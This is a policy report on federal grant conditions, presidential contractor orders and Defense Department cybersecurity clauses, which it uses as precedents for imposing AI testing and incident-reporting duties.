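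The Justice Department meanwhile added immigration terms to a formula grant for local policing. Recipients had to let federal agents into their jails and tell them when certain prisoners would be released. The First, Third, Seventh and Ninth Circuits ruled against these terms, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld them in 2020. The Supreme Court would normally have settled such a split. However, it dismissed the three pending cases in 2021 after the Biden administration dropped the policy and asked it to, according to Faulkner's *SCOTUS dismisses “sanctuary city” cases at Biden’s request*. The second Trump administration could therefore try again with no Supreme Court ruling against the policy.

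The federal government tried this on a larger scale with the condition on transportation grants that the Rhode Island court struck down in November 2025. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had announced the policy that April in a letter to every recipient of the department's funding, and twenty states sued before signing any agreement containing the condition. In *State of California v. United States Department of Transportation*, Chief Judge McConnell (2025) gave three grounds for ruling for the states.

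McConnell found that the department lacked statutory authority. It had argued that its founding statute gives it broad aims, including the general welfare and security of the country, and that Congress had placed few limits on the terms it could set. McConnell replied that this reasoning would let it impose any condition it liked. Some of the grant statutes end a list of specific criteria with a catch-all. One rail programme, for example, lets the secretary weigh private investment, past performance, planning and technical ratings, and then other factors relevant to delivering the project. McConnell held that such clauses do not cover matters unrelated to the list or to the programme.

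He also found the decision arbitrary and capricious, the standard under which the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside poorly reasoned agency action. The department had relied on immigration policy, a factor Congress had not meant it to consider. It had also failed to weigh how heavily states depended on the money or to explain what "cooperation" involved.

Finally, McConnell held that the condition violated the Spending Clause because it had no reasonable relation to roads and railways, was meant to coerce, and was probably too vague for a state to accept knowingly. This part of the ruling is the weakest guide to future cases, because McConnell referred to billions of dollars without calculating what share of any state's budget was at risk, the comparison that decided *NFIB*. Two months earlier, a judge who ruled against immigration terms on every Homeland Security grant went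 further, finding that states could not replace the disaster and public safety money from their own revenue (Reason, 2025). As McConnell said, the lack of authority alone would have been enough to strike the condition down.

The Justice Department filed a notice of appeal in January 2026 and later dropped the appeal. The decision settles the matter for this condition and these parties, but no appeals court reviewed it, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree. ENR's *DOJ Abandons Appeal Cementing Ruling on DOT Grant Conditions* goes too far in describing the matter as settled law.

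An appeals court did address the wider question that August, in *County of King v. Turner*. McKeown and Bumatay (2026) wrote opposing opinions on conditions that the housing and transportation departments added to grants for 31 cities, counties and local agencies after awarding the money. On appeal, the government stopped defending the duty to cooperate with immigration agents but defended the other conditions, including a ban on using homelessness grants to promote "gender ideology" or illegal immigration.

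Judge Margaret McKeown, writing for the majority of a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel, summed up the agencies' position as "the President made us do this" and looked for authority in the statutes. The homelessness statute lists seven specific duties, such as reporting on progress and keeping children in school, and an eighth, to comply with other terms the secretary sets to run the programme in "an effective and efficient manner". McKeown interpreted the eighth duty in light of the first seven, so the secretary could repeat duties already in law or add new ones like those on the list, but could not use the clause to pursue unrelated policies.

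Judge Patrick Bumatay thought Congress had given the choice to the executive. He wrote that someone has to decide what is effective and efficient, and that money spent on an extraneous cause can't be spent on housing. He found the seven duties too varied to limit the eighth. The majority answered that, on his view, it was hard to imagine any condition that would fall outside the clause. His reading fits the words "effective and efficient" well enough, but it would give every secretary with a similar clause a power that Congress ordinarily withheld from all of them. Two more of the panel's rulings would also have come out the other way.

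One of these required recipients to check immigration status with a federal database or an "equivalent" that the government approved. The housing department could not write verification rules because Congress had given that job to the Attorney General. Local governments also could not knowingly agree to the condition because no one could tell what would count as equivalent. An AI condition could easily repeat this mistake by requiring states to use a federal evaluation "or an equivalent approved test" with no standard for approval.

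The other condition required recipients to agree in advance that, under the False Claims Act, compliance with anti-discrimination law was material to the government's decision to pay. Whistleblowers can sue counties and cities under the act, though not states, so the concession could have deprived these recipients of a defence. The majority held that Congress defines materiality and courts apply the definition, so an agency cannot decide the question through a grant form. Bumatay viewed the concession as a truthful admission that a jury could still reject. If the majority's view prevails, an agency that wants to enforce local governments' AI attestations with triple damages will have to ask Congress for legislation or prove materiality case by case.

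In its preliminary decision, the panel found that the local governments were likely to win and left their Spending Clause claims for later. It also narrowed the trial judge's order in one respect, allowing the agencies to demand a promise of non-discrimination in the programmes they fund. Both judges agreed on this because a civil-rights statute authorises that requirement.

### What agencies may add, and where judges want Congress

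Agencies sometimes win these cases. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld the Justice Department's decision to give extra points in a competition for police-hiring grants to applicants that chose to work on illegal immigration. The statute left the department room to design the competition, and an applicant could win without the points. Bullock expects discretionary grant statutes to vary in how much room they leave agencies, with some so open that an agency can refuse money for almost any reason. Bonus points for cities that test their AI systems would be the legally safest condition an agency could add on its own.

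The Supreme Court allowed a much stronger condition in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022). The Medicare and Medicaid statutes let the health secretary set conditions necessary for patients' health and safety, and the secretary had required hospitals and nursing homes that receive money from these programs to vaccinate their staff. Congress had never mentioned such a rule, but five justices upheld it because the secretary had long regulated infection control under this power. A requirement that hospitals test diagnostic AI before relying on it would have a similar basis, although it would bind hospitals and not state legislatures.

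On the same day, the Court blocked a rule that would have made large employers require workers to be vaccinated or regularly tested. It relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, and broad or vague wording is not enough. The Court first used the doctrine's name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), a case about a plan to cancel some $430 billion in student loans, it rejected the argument that the doctrine covers only regulation. Roberts wrote that control of the purse is among Congress's most important powers.

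Two older rules protect states by requiring clear statutory language. *Pennhurst* requires it for grant conditions. *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), a case about the retirement age of state judges, requires unmistakably clear language before a court will read a federal statute as displacing a traditional state power. In *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, McGrail (2026) argues that all three rules favour the states where a statute is ambiguous, and that they apply with special force to AI because most grant statutes never mention it. McGrail is writing about the attempt to use broadband money against state AI laws, but the argument applies equally to an agency that wants more AI regulation.

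How much it matters would probably depend on scale. A health department that told states to check their Medicaid claims software for errors would be doing ordinary programme management, and a judge would have little reason to ask for special authorisation. The same department would struggle to defend a requirement that states license the companies that build large language models.

Courts disagree about how much detail an agency may supply once Congress has written a condition. Congress barred states from using 2021 pandemic aid to offset a tax cut "directly or indirectly". The Eleventh Circuit in 2023 and the Fifth Circuit in 2024 found this too vague for a state to understand, and held that Treasury regulations could not repair it. But in 2024 the Sixth Circuit let the health department withhold family-planning money from Tennessee over a counselling duty that appeared in regulations, because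 the statute made clear that regulations would apply. The Supreme Court wrote in 1985, in a dispute over Kentucky's school grants, that Congress need not resolve every possible ambiguity in advance. Drafters who want a condition to be safe in every circuit would put the duty to test, the programmes it covers and the penalty into the statute, and leave only technical matters such as sample sizes to the agency.

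Even when a state has a strong case, the timing of its lawsuit can affect which court hears it. In two emergency rulings in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that grant recipients seeking payment of terminated grants must go to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court for money claims against the government. In the second ruling, on medical research grants, it left in place a decision against the agency's underlying policy. McConnell relied on this distinction between payment claims and policy challenges when he kept the transportation case, because the states were contesting a term in future agreements they had not yet signed. A state that signs first and objects only after losing the money may have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which cannot strike down the condition.

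According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, the government has also argued in the second San Francisco suit that courts cannot review the cities' Spending Clause claims at all, relying on *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Court held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. When a Ninth Circuit panel heard the San Francisco case in December 2025, judges appointed by Trump asked whether his new orders actually require agencies to cut anything, and Daily Journal's *9th Circuit appears ready to lift block on Trump sanctuary-city funding order* predicted a reversal. A reversal on that basis would affect when cities can sue but leave open whether the conditions are lawful. In March 2026 the First Circuit rejected a similar procedural argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First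 Circuit* (2026). It held that the White House's withdrawal of the memo freezing federal grants did not end the dispute over the freeze itself.

### Weak limits, or limits worth enforcing

Many scholars regard the constitutional limits as weak in practice. The Supreme Court has never struck down a condition as unrelated to its programme or as contrary to the general welfare, and it has found coercion only once, in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). *Spending Coercion and Commandeering* (2025), from the legal newsletter One First, calls it a bedrock principle that Congress can achieve through spending what it could not order directly, but treats using conditions to make states enforce federal law as a harder question. Samuel Bagenstos's *The Anti-Leveraging Principle and the Spending Clause After NFIB* (2013) reads even *NFIB* narrowly, arguing that Congress crosses the line only when it uses a large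 and entrenched programme to force states into a separate one. Few grant conditions do this, and a drafter can avoid it.

McGrail gives another reason why the limits seldom decide a case. A judge who accepts that a statute authorises an agency's condition has usually already accepted that the condition relates to the programme, and a judge who finds no authority need not reach the Constitution. *County of King* followed this pattern. So a condition that Congress enacts in clear words would meet little resistance, and the immigration rulings, although the states won, are weak evidence of what Congress may do.

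Lynn Baker argued for a much stricter rule in *Conditional Federal Spending After Lopez* (1995). She wanted courts to presume a condition invalid if it makes states do something that Congress could not require directly, unless the money merely reimburses them for doing it. She worried that a majority of states could use federal money to impose their preferences on the rest, and that the states most dependent on grants would be the least able to refuse. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor at George Mason University, also wants courts to enforce relatedness firmly. In Reason (2025), he called the preliminary order in the transportation case "obviously right". He told Bloomberg Government, in *Trump Squares Off With San Francisco in Sanctuary City Rematch*, that he would be surprised if five justices upheld the sanctuary funding orders.

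The problem with strict review is that judges would have to decide what each programme is for. Alcohol is highly relevant to the highway programme if its purpose is safe travel, but irrelevant if its purpose is only to build roads. O'Connor's version partly avoids this problem because judges would ask only whether the condition governs how the money is used. But it would have struck down the drinking-age condition, and probably the helmet and 0.08 conditions, some of which saved lives.

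If Congress made testing benefits software a condition of the grant that pays for those benefits, the condition would pass even O'Connor's stricter version of the relatedness test in *South Dakota v. Dole*, because it governs how the state runs the programme. Requiring the state to license AI developers as a condition of the same grant would fail her version and might well fail Rehnquist's.

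## Presidential orders that set social rules for contractors, 1941–2025

The Constitution gives states some protections from federal pressure that companies lack. Nobody has a right to a federal contract, and a firm that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. Since 1941, presidents have used their control over contract terms to set rules for contractors on race, pay, immigration and vaccination that Congress had not passed for employers in general. A president who wanted AI safety rules quickly would probably use the same power, though judges still disagree about how far it extends.

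### From defence plants to affirmative action

Many defence contractors refused to hire black workers as the country rearmed in early 1941. A. Philip Randolph, who led a union of railway porters, threatened to bring tens of thousands of marchers to Washington. Days before the march, President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 8802, which banned discrimination by race, creed, colour or national origin in defence industries and required defence contracts to include that ban. Randolph called off the march. A new committee heard workers' complaints but had little power to punish anyone, and Congress stopped funding it after the war. Congress did not ban job discrimination by private employers generally until 1964.

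Later presidents kept the clause and added to it. President Kennedy told contractors in 1961 to take "affirmative action" against discrimination. Under President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 of 1965, a company with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 had to write a yearly plan for each workplace. The plan had to show where the company employed fewer minority workers than the local supply of qualified people would suggest, and set goals and timetables for closing the gap. President Johnson extended the order to women in 1967. The duty applied to the whole company, including sites that did no federal work, and so covered about a fifth of American workers.

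### The 1949 act and its "economy and efficiency"

Presidents now usually base such orders on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. Congress passed it after a commission under former President Hoover urged the government to modernise its buying, according to the opinion in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn*. The act is meant to make government purchasing economical and efficient, and it lets the president issue the directives he considers necessary for that. The statute behind much defence purchasing has no such wording, according to The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022), so presidents cite only the 1949 act even for orders that cover defence contracts.

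*Kahn* arose from President Carter's attempt to control inflation. In 1978 he told agencies to withhold large contracts from companies that broke his voluntary limits on wage and price increases. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, sued because Congress had refused to authorise mandatory controls. The D.C. Circuit heard the case on June 13, 1979 and ruled for Carter nine days later. It required a "sufficiently close nexus" between the order and economy and efficiency in purchasing, and found one because lower contractor prices should reduce the government's costs. The court still considered the limits voluntary, since a company could decline federal work. The majority added that it was not giving the president a blank check.

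Later judges applied this nexus test generously. In 2003 the same court upheld President George W. Bush's order requiring contractors to post notices about workers' right not to pay for a union's political activities, though it conceded that the link to efficient purchasing might seem weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* concludes that even an "attenuated link" may be enough.

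In 1981, the Fourth Circuit found the link to federal procurement too weak when the Labor Department tried to apply Executive Order 11246 to Liberty Mutual, an insurer that held no federal contract but sold workers' compensation policies to companies that did. An AI clause that applied to every supplier of every contractor could fail for the same reason. A developer whose model runs inside the product an agency is buying would be much closer to the purchase than Liberty Mutual was.

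An order can also fail because it conflicts with another statute. In 1995, after Congress failed to pass a ban on permanently replacing strikers, President Clinton barred agencies from buying from companies that did so. The Justice Department relied on *Kahn*, arguing that every court to consider the 1949 act had read it as a broad grant of authority. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down the order without deciding whether it served economy and efficiency. Federal labour law leaves employers free to hire permanent replacements, and the court held that the president could not use contracts to take that freedom away from thousands of companies.

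The same argument failed against a rule requiring contractors to use E-Verify, a federal system that checks electronically whether a new employee may work in the United States. Congress had made the system largely voluntary and barred immigration officials from requiring it, but President Bush imposed the rule in 2008. A federal judge in Maryland upheld it in 2009, partly because the bar applied to those officials and did not mention the president. The E-Verify clause exempts contracts for off-the-shelf commercial products, which would include most chatbots.

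### Vaccines and wages

President Biden relied on the 1949 act twice in 2021. In September he ordered contractors to follow guidance from a White House task force. The guidance required COVID-19 vaccination for nearly everyone who worked on a covered contract or alongside people who did. The administration argued that this would promote economy and efficiency because vaccinated workers would miss fewer days and finish contracts on time.

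The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits all kept Biden's vaccine mandate for federal contractors blocked for the states and companies that had sued. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that Congress wanted an efficient government purchasing system, which is different from efficient contractors. If the president could impose any rule that kept contractors' staff healthy and at work, the court reasoned, he could regulate their diet or exercise. The Fifth Circuit applied the major questions doctrine because the order imposed a medical requirement on millions of workers. Only the Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate, and it later vacated that decision as moot because Biden had withdrawn the order, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation.

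Biden's other order, in April 2021, raised the minimum wage on federal contracts to $15 an hour. President Obama had set it at $10.10 in 2014, and in 2018 President Trump exempted companies that run hunting and rafting trips on federal land, as Colorado Politics (2024) reported. Biden ended the exemption, and a Colorado rafting company sued. In *Bradford v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2024), two of three Tenth Circuit judges thought the order was closely enough connected to efficient purchasing. The third thought the 1949 act itself was unconstitutional because it gives the president lawmaking power with too little guidance.

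Six months later a divided Ninth Circuit panel reached the opposite result in *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024), holding that neither the act's statement of purpose nor its operative provisions let the president set wages. In January 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the rafting company's appeal and, as Perkins Coie notes, gave no reason. The next month the Fifth Circuit, which had ruled against the vaccine mandate, upheld the wage order. Courts therefore have no settled rule on whether a president may set a contractor's terms of employment.

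### Did contractor duties change workplaces?

Executive Order 11246 lasted longer than any other order of this kind, and economists have studied it in detail. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used the staffing reports that large employers filed with the government from 1978 to 2004. He studied 36,030 workplaces whose companies became federal contractors and later stopped, and compared them with workplaces that had never belonged to a contractor. Because companies won their first contracts in different years, he could separate the effect of the order's requirements from national trends.

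Before the first contract, the black share of employees at these workplaces was not changing relative to the comparison group. Five years after it, the share had risen by about 0.9 percentage points, against an average of about 14 percent. When the companies stopped being contractors and no longer had to comply, the share kept rising, by roughly another 0.8 points over five years. Miller found that the gains lasted just as well in companies that never won another contract, which suggests that the hope of winning one does not explain them.

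Miller thinks the duty led employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as trained personnel staff, job tests and ties with schools. Once a company has these, it has little reason to discard them. He calls the evidence suggestive and cannot rule out other causes, such as managers changing their beliefs about black workers.

Kurtulus (2015), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, found much smaller gains. She followed more than 100,000 firms from 1973 to 2003 and compared each firm's workforce in years when it was a contractor with years when it was not. Becoming a contractor raised the share of black women by 0.041 percentage points and of black men by 0.040. Native American workers also gained, while the share of white women fell by 0.122 points. The gains lasted after contracts ended. Contractors pulled ahead of other firms fastest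 in the 1970s and early 1980s, before the Reagan administration cut enforcement.

The two studies differ mainly in what they count as a firm without the policy. Both suggest that former contractors keep hiring more black workers. If so, treating those firms' later years as unaffected by the policy hides much of its effect. The Richmond Fed, a regional central bank, gives this explanation for the gap between the estimates. Miller's figure is therefore the better guide to the size of the effect, though even his estimate amounts to one additional black employee in a workplace of about 110 after five years.

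In an unfinished draft, *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022) found no effect between 2001 and 2014. They looked at new contractors, companies just above and below the $50,000 threshold, and companies the Labor Department had audited. Even audits made no measurable difference. They blame weak enforcement, since the office in charge lost 28 percent of its staff between 2001 and 2010.

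Enforcement had never been heavy. The office reviewed about 1 percent of covered workplaces in 2004, according to Miller, and the government had barred only 43 companies from federal work by 2001, out of more than half a million contractors since 1972. About half of the 43 had refused to write a plan or hand over data, and companies that only missed their goals faced little risk of penalty.

An AI safety requirement might have a similarly lasting effect if it led a developer to hire testers and build evaluation tools that it kept using. A requirement that a company could meet by filing an annual form would have a less lasting effect. Testing a powerful model also costs money every time, so a developer that lost its federal contract would have more reason to stop testing than an employer would have to stop using a good recruitment office.

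### How quickly a successor can undo an order

| Duty on contractors | Introduced | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity and affirmative action (Order 11246) | Johnson, 1965 | Trump, January 2025 |
| Wage and price limits | Carter, 1978 | Reagan, January 1981 |
| Notice of rights over union dues | Bush, 1992 | Clinton, 1993; Bush's son restored it in 2001 and Obama ended it in 2009 |
| E-Verify | Bush, 2008 | Still in force |
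| $15 minimum wage | Biden, 2021 | Trump, March 2025 |
| COVID-19 vaccination | Biden, 2021 | Biden, May 2023 |

A president can revoke an executive order by signing another. Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on the second day of his second term, and three days later the acting labour secretary told staff to stop enforcing it. The replacement instead required contractors and grant recipients to certify that they ran no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that break anti-discrimination law, and to agree that the certification was material to payment under the False Claims Act, as the law firm Venable (2026) describes.

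In March 2026 Trump went further with an order that forbids contractors to treat people differently by race in hiring, training or contracting. The White House's *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* bases the order on the 1949 act and argues that DEI programmes raise contractors' costs, which they pass on to the government. The ban also covers subcontractors at every level, and a company that breaks it can lose its contract and its right to bid.

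Agencies carried out the order quickly. In April the council that maintains the FAR issued a model class deviation for the whole government. According to Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398*, officials had until July 24 to add the clause to existing contracts by agreement, and had to consider ending a contract if the company refused.

In the first court test of the new order, Judge Adam Abelson declined in October 2026 to block it, as Wiessner (2026) reported in *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*. Abelson reasoned that the order forbids only intentional discrimination, which federal law already prohibits. That reasoning would do little to protect an AI order, because most testing and reporting duties would be new. Nineteen states and the District of Columbia are suing separately over how agencies put the DEI order into effect.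 According to the National Law Review, they claim that the agencies skipped public comment and wrote terms too vague to follow.

### Speech outside the contract

The First Amendment gives private recipients their strongest protection against funding conditions. Under a 2003 law, organisations could receive federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some organisations feared that such a policy would lose them the trust of the prostitutes they worked with. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the condition violated the First Amendment.

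Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may set conditions on what federal money pays for, but may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. The government could refuse to pay for any activity that promoted prostitution. The pledge went further and governed all of an organisation's speech, because an organisation cannot profess a belief only while it is spending federal money. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the government was merely choosing partners that shared its aims. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court had upheld a narrower condition, a ban on abortion counselling in federally funded family-planning projects, on the grounds that clinics could still offer it separately with other money.

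The 2026 DEI order has fared well in court so far, partly because of the distinction between funded work and everything else. Its clause covers conduct "in connection with the performance of work under this contract", and the judge's view that it reaches no further somewhat reassured the group that sued on behalf of professors and contractors. He also thought the free-speech challenge was unlikely to succeed, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*.

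Most AI safety duties would be permitted. An agency may specify how a model it buys must behave and ask for test results and incident reports about it. It could not make a developer declare that advanced AI does or does not threaten humanity. A clause dictating how the developer's public chatbot discusses politics would be very hard to defend, although courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output.

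Contractors also have some protection against punishment for their opinions. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county ended a rubbish hauler's contract after he criticised its commissioners, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can forbid this. Judges weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer. This protection matters to AI developers that argue publicly with the agencies they supply, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon in 2026.

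A November 2026 order may test these limits again. Trump told contractors to consult the administration about inquiries from Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged, as CBS News reported in *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). A developer that reported an AI incident to an agency might need clearance before telling a congressional committee about its exchanges with that agency.

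### What a presidential AI order would have to show

If an executive order made testing and incident reporting conditions of selling language models to agencies, any court would require the White House to show a close enough nexus between those duties and economical, efficient purchasing, and the order could not contradict a statute. The nexus would be easy to explain because a model that leaks agency files or deletes records directly costs the government money. The case for the vaccine mandate was less direct, since it depended on a chain of reasoning about sick leave and delay.

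Courts that read the 1949 act narrowly would also ask whether the order concerned the government's purchasing or the contractor's business in general. A requirement to test the model the government is buying should pass, since it is a quality standard for a product. A requirement to test every model the developer builds, including those it keeps for its own use, would resemble the vaccine mandate and invite courts to apply the major questions doctrine. Limiting the order to purchased models would be legally safer, and it would still protect other customers because agencies generally buy the same models as everyone else.

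Congress could avoid the nexus question by writing the duty into a statute. Judges would then ask only whether the clause matched the statute and whether it violated the Constitution. Congress has set rules for contractors by statute before, on construction wages in 1931 and, more recently, on cybersecurity in its annual defence acts.

A statute would also outlast the president who signed it. Laws passed in 1973 and 1974 require contractors to take affirmative action for disabled people and certain veterans, and both remained in force when Trump revoked Executive Order 11246. A president can still cut the staff who enforce a statute, as the Reagan administration did with affirmative action, but cannot remove the duty without Congress.

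## Cybersecurity clauses for contractors and what they achieved, 2013–2026

The Defense Department has used contracts for more than a decade to make its suppliers follow a technical security standard. This is the closest precedent for spreading AI safety requirements by contract. The clauses have faced much less legal resistance than wage and vaccine orders did, because they protect the government's own information and Congress has backed them in its annual defence acts. Getting companies to comply has been much harder. Many suppliers signed the clauses without doing what they had promised, and in 2026 the department suspended its plan for outside compliance checks.

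### Fifteen basic rules and a 72-hour deadline

The least demanding rule is FAR clause 52.204-21. Since 2016 it has applied to any agency's contractor whose computers hold federal contract information, meaning information the government supplies or pays for under a contract and does not intend to publish. The clause lists 15 precautions, such as limiting access to authorised users, escorting visitors, updating antivirus software and wiping disks before throwing them away. It does not require the contractor to report breaches or prove compliance to the agency.

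The Defense Department asks more of companies that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret, such as engineering drawings for a helicopter part. Its clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, dates from November 2013 and at first listed 51 controls from the catalogue that federal agencies use for their own systems. In August 2015 the department replaced that list with Special Publication 800-171, a standard that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written for outside organisations. Companies said they could not comply at once, so the department gave them until the end of 2017. Three months before that deadline, it told them that a written plan for closing their remaining gaps would be enough.

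A contractor that discovers a cyber incident has 72 hours to report it through a Defense Department website. It must first review which computers and accounts the intruder reached and whether they held defence information. It must send the department any malicious software it isolates, keep copies of the affected systems for 90 days, and give government investigators access if they ask. Subcontractors that hold the same kind of information have the same duties and must give the report's number to the company that hired them. The prime contractor therefore learns of the incident even if it never sees the details.

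The clause covers only defence information and the systems that hold it, so an AI developer whose model weights were stolen from a network without such information would not have to report the theft to the department. An AI clause would need its own definition of an incident. The department also leaves the existing clause out of contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, which would exempt many chatbot subscriptions.

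### How a contractor scores itself

The version of SP 800-171 that the department currently enforces has 110 requirements in 14 families, from access control to physical security. Under a scoring method the department finalized in 2020, a company starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 points for each requirement it has not fully met. The 5-point deductions are for gaps that could let an intruder take over the network or steal its data. The lowest possible score is −203.

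Companies can earn partial credit on only two requirements, encryption and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company cannot receive a score without a system security plan, which describes its network and how it meets each requirement.

Suppose a machine shop has a security plan and meets every requirement except these eight:

| Gap | Points lost |
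|---|---|
| No security training for staff | 5 |
| No logs of what users do on the network | 5 |
| No scans for known weaknesses | 5 |
| Multifactor authentication only for administrators and remote users | 3 |
| Encryption software that the government has not validated | 3 |
| Staff may reuse old passwords | 1 |
| Idle screens do not lock | 1 |
| No security notice at login | 1 |
| **Total** | **24** |

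The shop has met 102 of the 110 requirements, or 93 percent, but its score is 110 − 24 = 86. From November 2020 the department required bidders that handle CUI to post such a score, no more than three years old, in its supplier database. It set no minimum, so a company that truthfully reported a score of −100 could still win a contract.

The later certification programme added a pass mark. A company needs the full 110 points, or at least 88 with only minor gaps left, and it must close those gaps within 180 days. The machine shop would have to start its training, logging and scanning, and extend multifactor authentication to everyone. That would raise its score to 104, and it could then win a contract while it replaced its encryption software and fixed the three small items.

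These weights depend on broad agreement among security specialists about which gaps intruders exploit. An AI score would need similar agreement on, for instance, how many points a developer should lose for not testing whether its model helps with cyberattacks, compared with keeping poor records of its training data.

The Defense Department has had trouble meeting the standard itself. GAO reported in 2022 that the department's components had implemented 70 to 79 percent of similar requirements on their own systems holding controlled unclassified information (CUI).

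### Certification and its suspension

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, Congress told the Defense Department to create a consistent cybersecurity framework for contractors, which led to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its main purpose was to check whether companies had met existing security requirements, and it added few new ones. The first version, in 2020, had five levels and would have required an outside assessment of every company that handled the department's information. After small businesses objected to the cost, the department cut the levels to three in November 2021 and let many companies assess themselves. It completed the programme rule in October 2024.

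| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who was to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | An accredited private assessor every three years, or the company itself if the information is not defence-related |
| 3 | CUI for critical programmes | 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At each level the company must also affirm every year that it still complies. The department expected about 37 percent of its suppliers to need Level 2, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). It expected nearly all of those to need an outside assessor, with only 2 percent of all suppliers able to reach Level 2 by assessing themselves.

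The department planned to introduce the levels in four phases, according to the National Law Review. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, when the contract rule took effect, and mostly required self-assessments. Phase 2, a year later, was to make outside certification at Level 2 a condition of new contracts. Phase 3, in November 2027, would have extended that condition to renewals of existing contracts and introduced Level 3. Phase 4, in November 2028, would have put a CMMC requirement in every relevant contract.

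On July 13, 2026, the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended CMMC Phase 2 with immediate effect. The programme had created "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens", according to the department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* explains that the suspension also stopped the two later phases. A second memorandum told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside and government certification from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

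Companies must still meet all 110 requirements, assess themselves and report incidents within 72 hours. Morgan Lewis' *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements but Cybersecurity Obligations Remain* (2026) notes that contracting officers may not demand an outside certificate during the suspension. The government will carry out some assessments itself, with a list of ten basic security measures as a practical benchmark, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). NCMBC's *CMMC Phase II White Paper* (2026), from a business centre in North Carolina, stresses that each firm's duties depend on its own contracts and subcontracts, so a supplier may still owe a certificate to the larger company it works for.

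A task force with members from across the department, the White House and the Small Business Administration had 60 days to review the programme (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*, 2026). It asked industry for advice on seven subjects (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, 2026). The department received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). Companies that dislike a rule have more reason to write in, so the responses are a poor guide to opinion among suppliers generally.

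Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems. CMMC therefore appears to have still been in Phase 1 at the start of December 2026, with companies assessing their own compliance.

### What auditors and surveys found

The strongest evidence on compliance comes from audits by the department's inspector general. A 2019 audit of about ten contractors that held CUI found that they did not consistently carry out the required measures. Some had no multifactor authentication, used weak passwords or left known vulnerabilities unfixed. Contracting offices had no process for checking compliance, and some did not know which of their contractors held CUI. A 2022 audit of ten universities and research organisations found similar failures. The inspector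 general did not choose these organisations at random, so the audits cannot give a failure rate for all suppliers, but they show that some organisations still lacked the same basic measures years after the 2017 deadline.

Government assessors who score contractors on site have also found that companies most often fail the requirements for validated encryption and multifactor authentication. Companies can easily overstate their compliance with both, and outsiders can easily check it.

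A better test would be to re-score a random sample of companies that had scored themselves and publish the difference, which the department does not appear to have done. The largest published gap comes from a fraud case in which a contractor gave itself 104 points and a consultant later gave it −142. The case came to light because an insider complained, so the contractor's error was probably much larger than the typical one.

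GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the department's plans for CMMC covered six of the seven elements of a complete strategy but largely omitted outside factors, such as whether there would be enough assessors. Neither that report nor an earlier one from 2021 measured whether contractors' networks had become harder to break into.

Industry surveys, paid for by companies that sell compliance services, are more pessimistic than the audits. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors commissioned by CyberSheath, which manages security for defence contractors, only 13 percent had a score of 70 or more. In its later surveys, the share that felt completely ready for an assessment fell from 8 percent in 2023 to 4 percent in 2024 and 1 percent in 2025. The share probably fell because companies had learned more about what an assessor would ask for, not because their security got worse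 each year.

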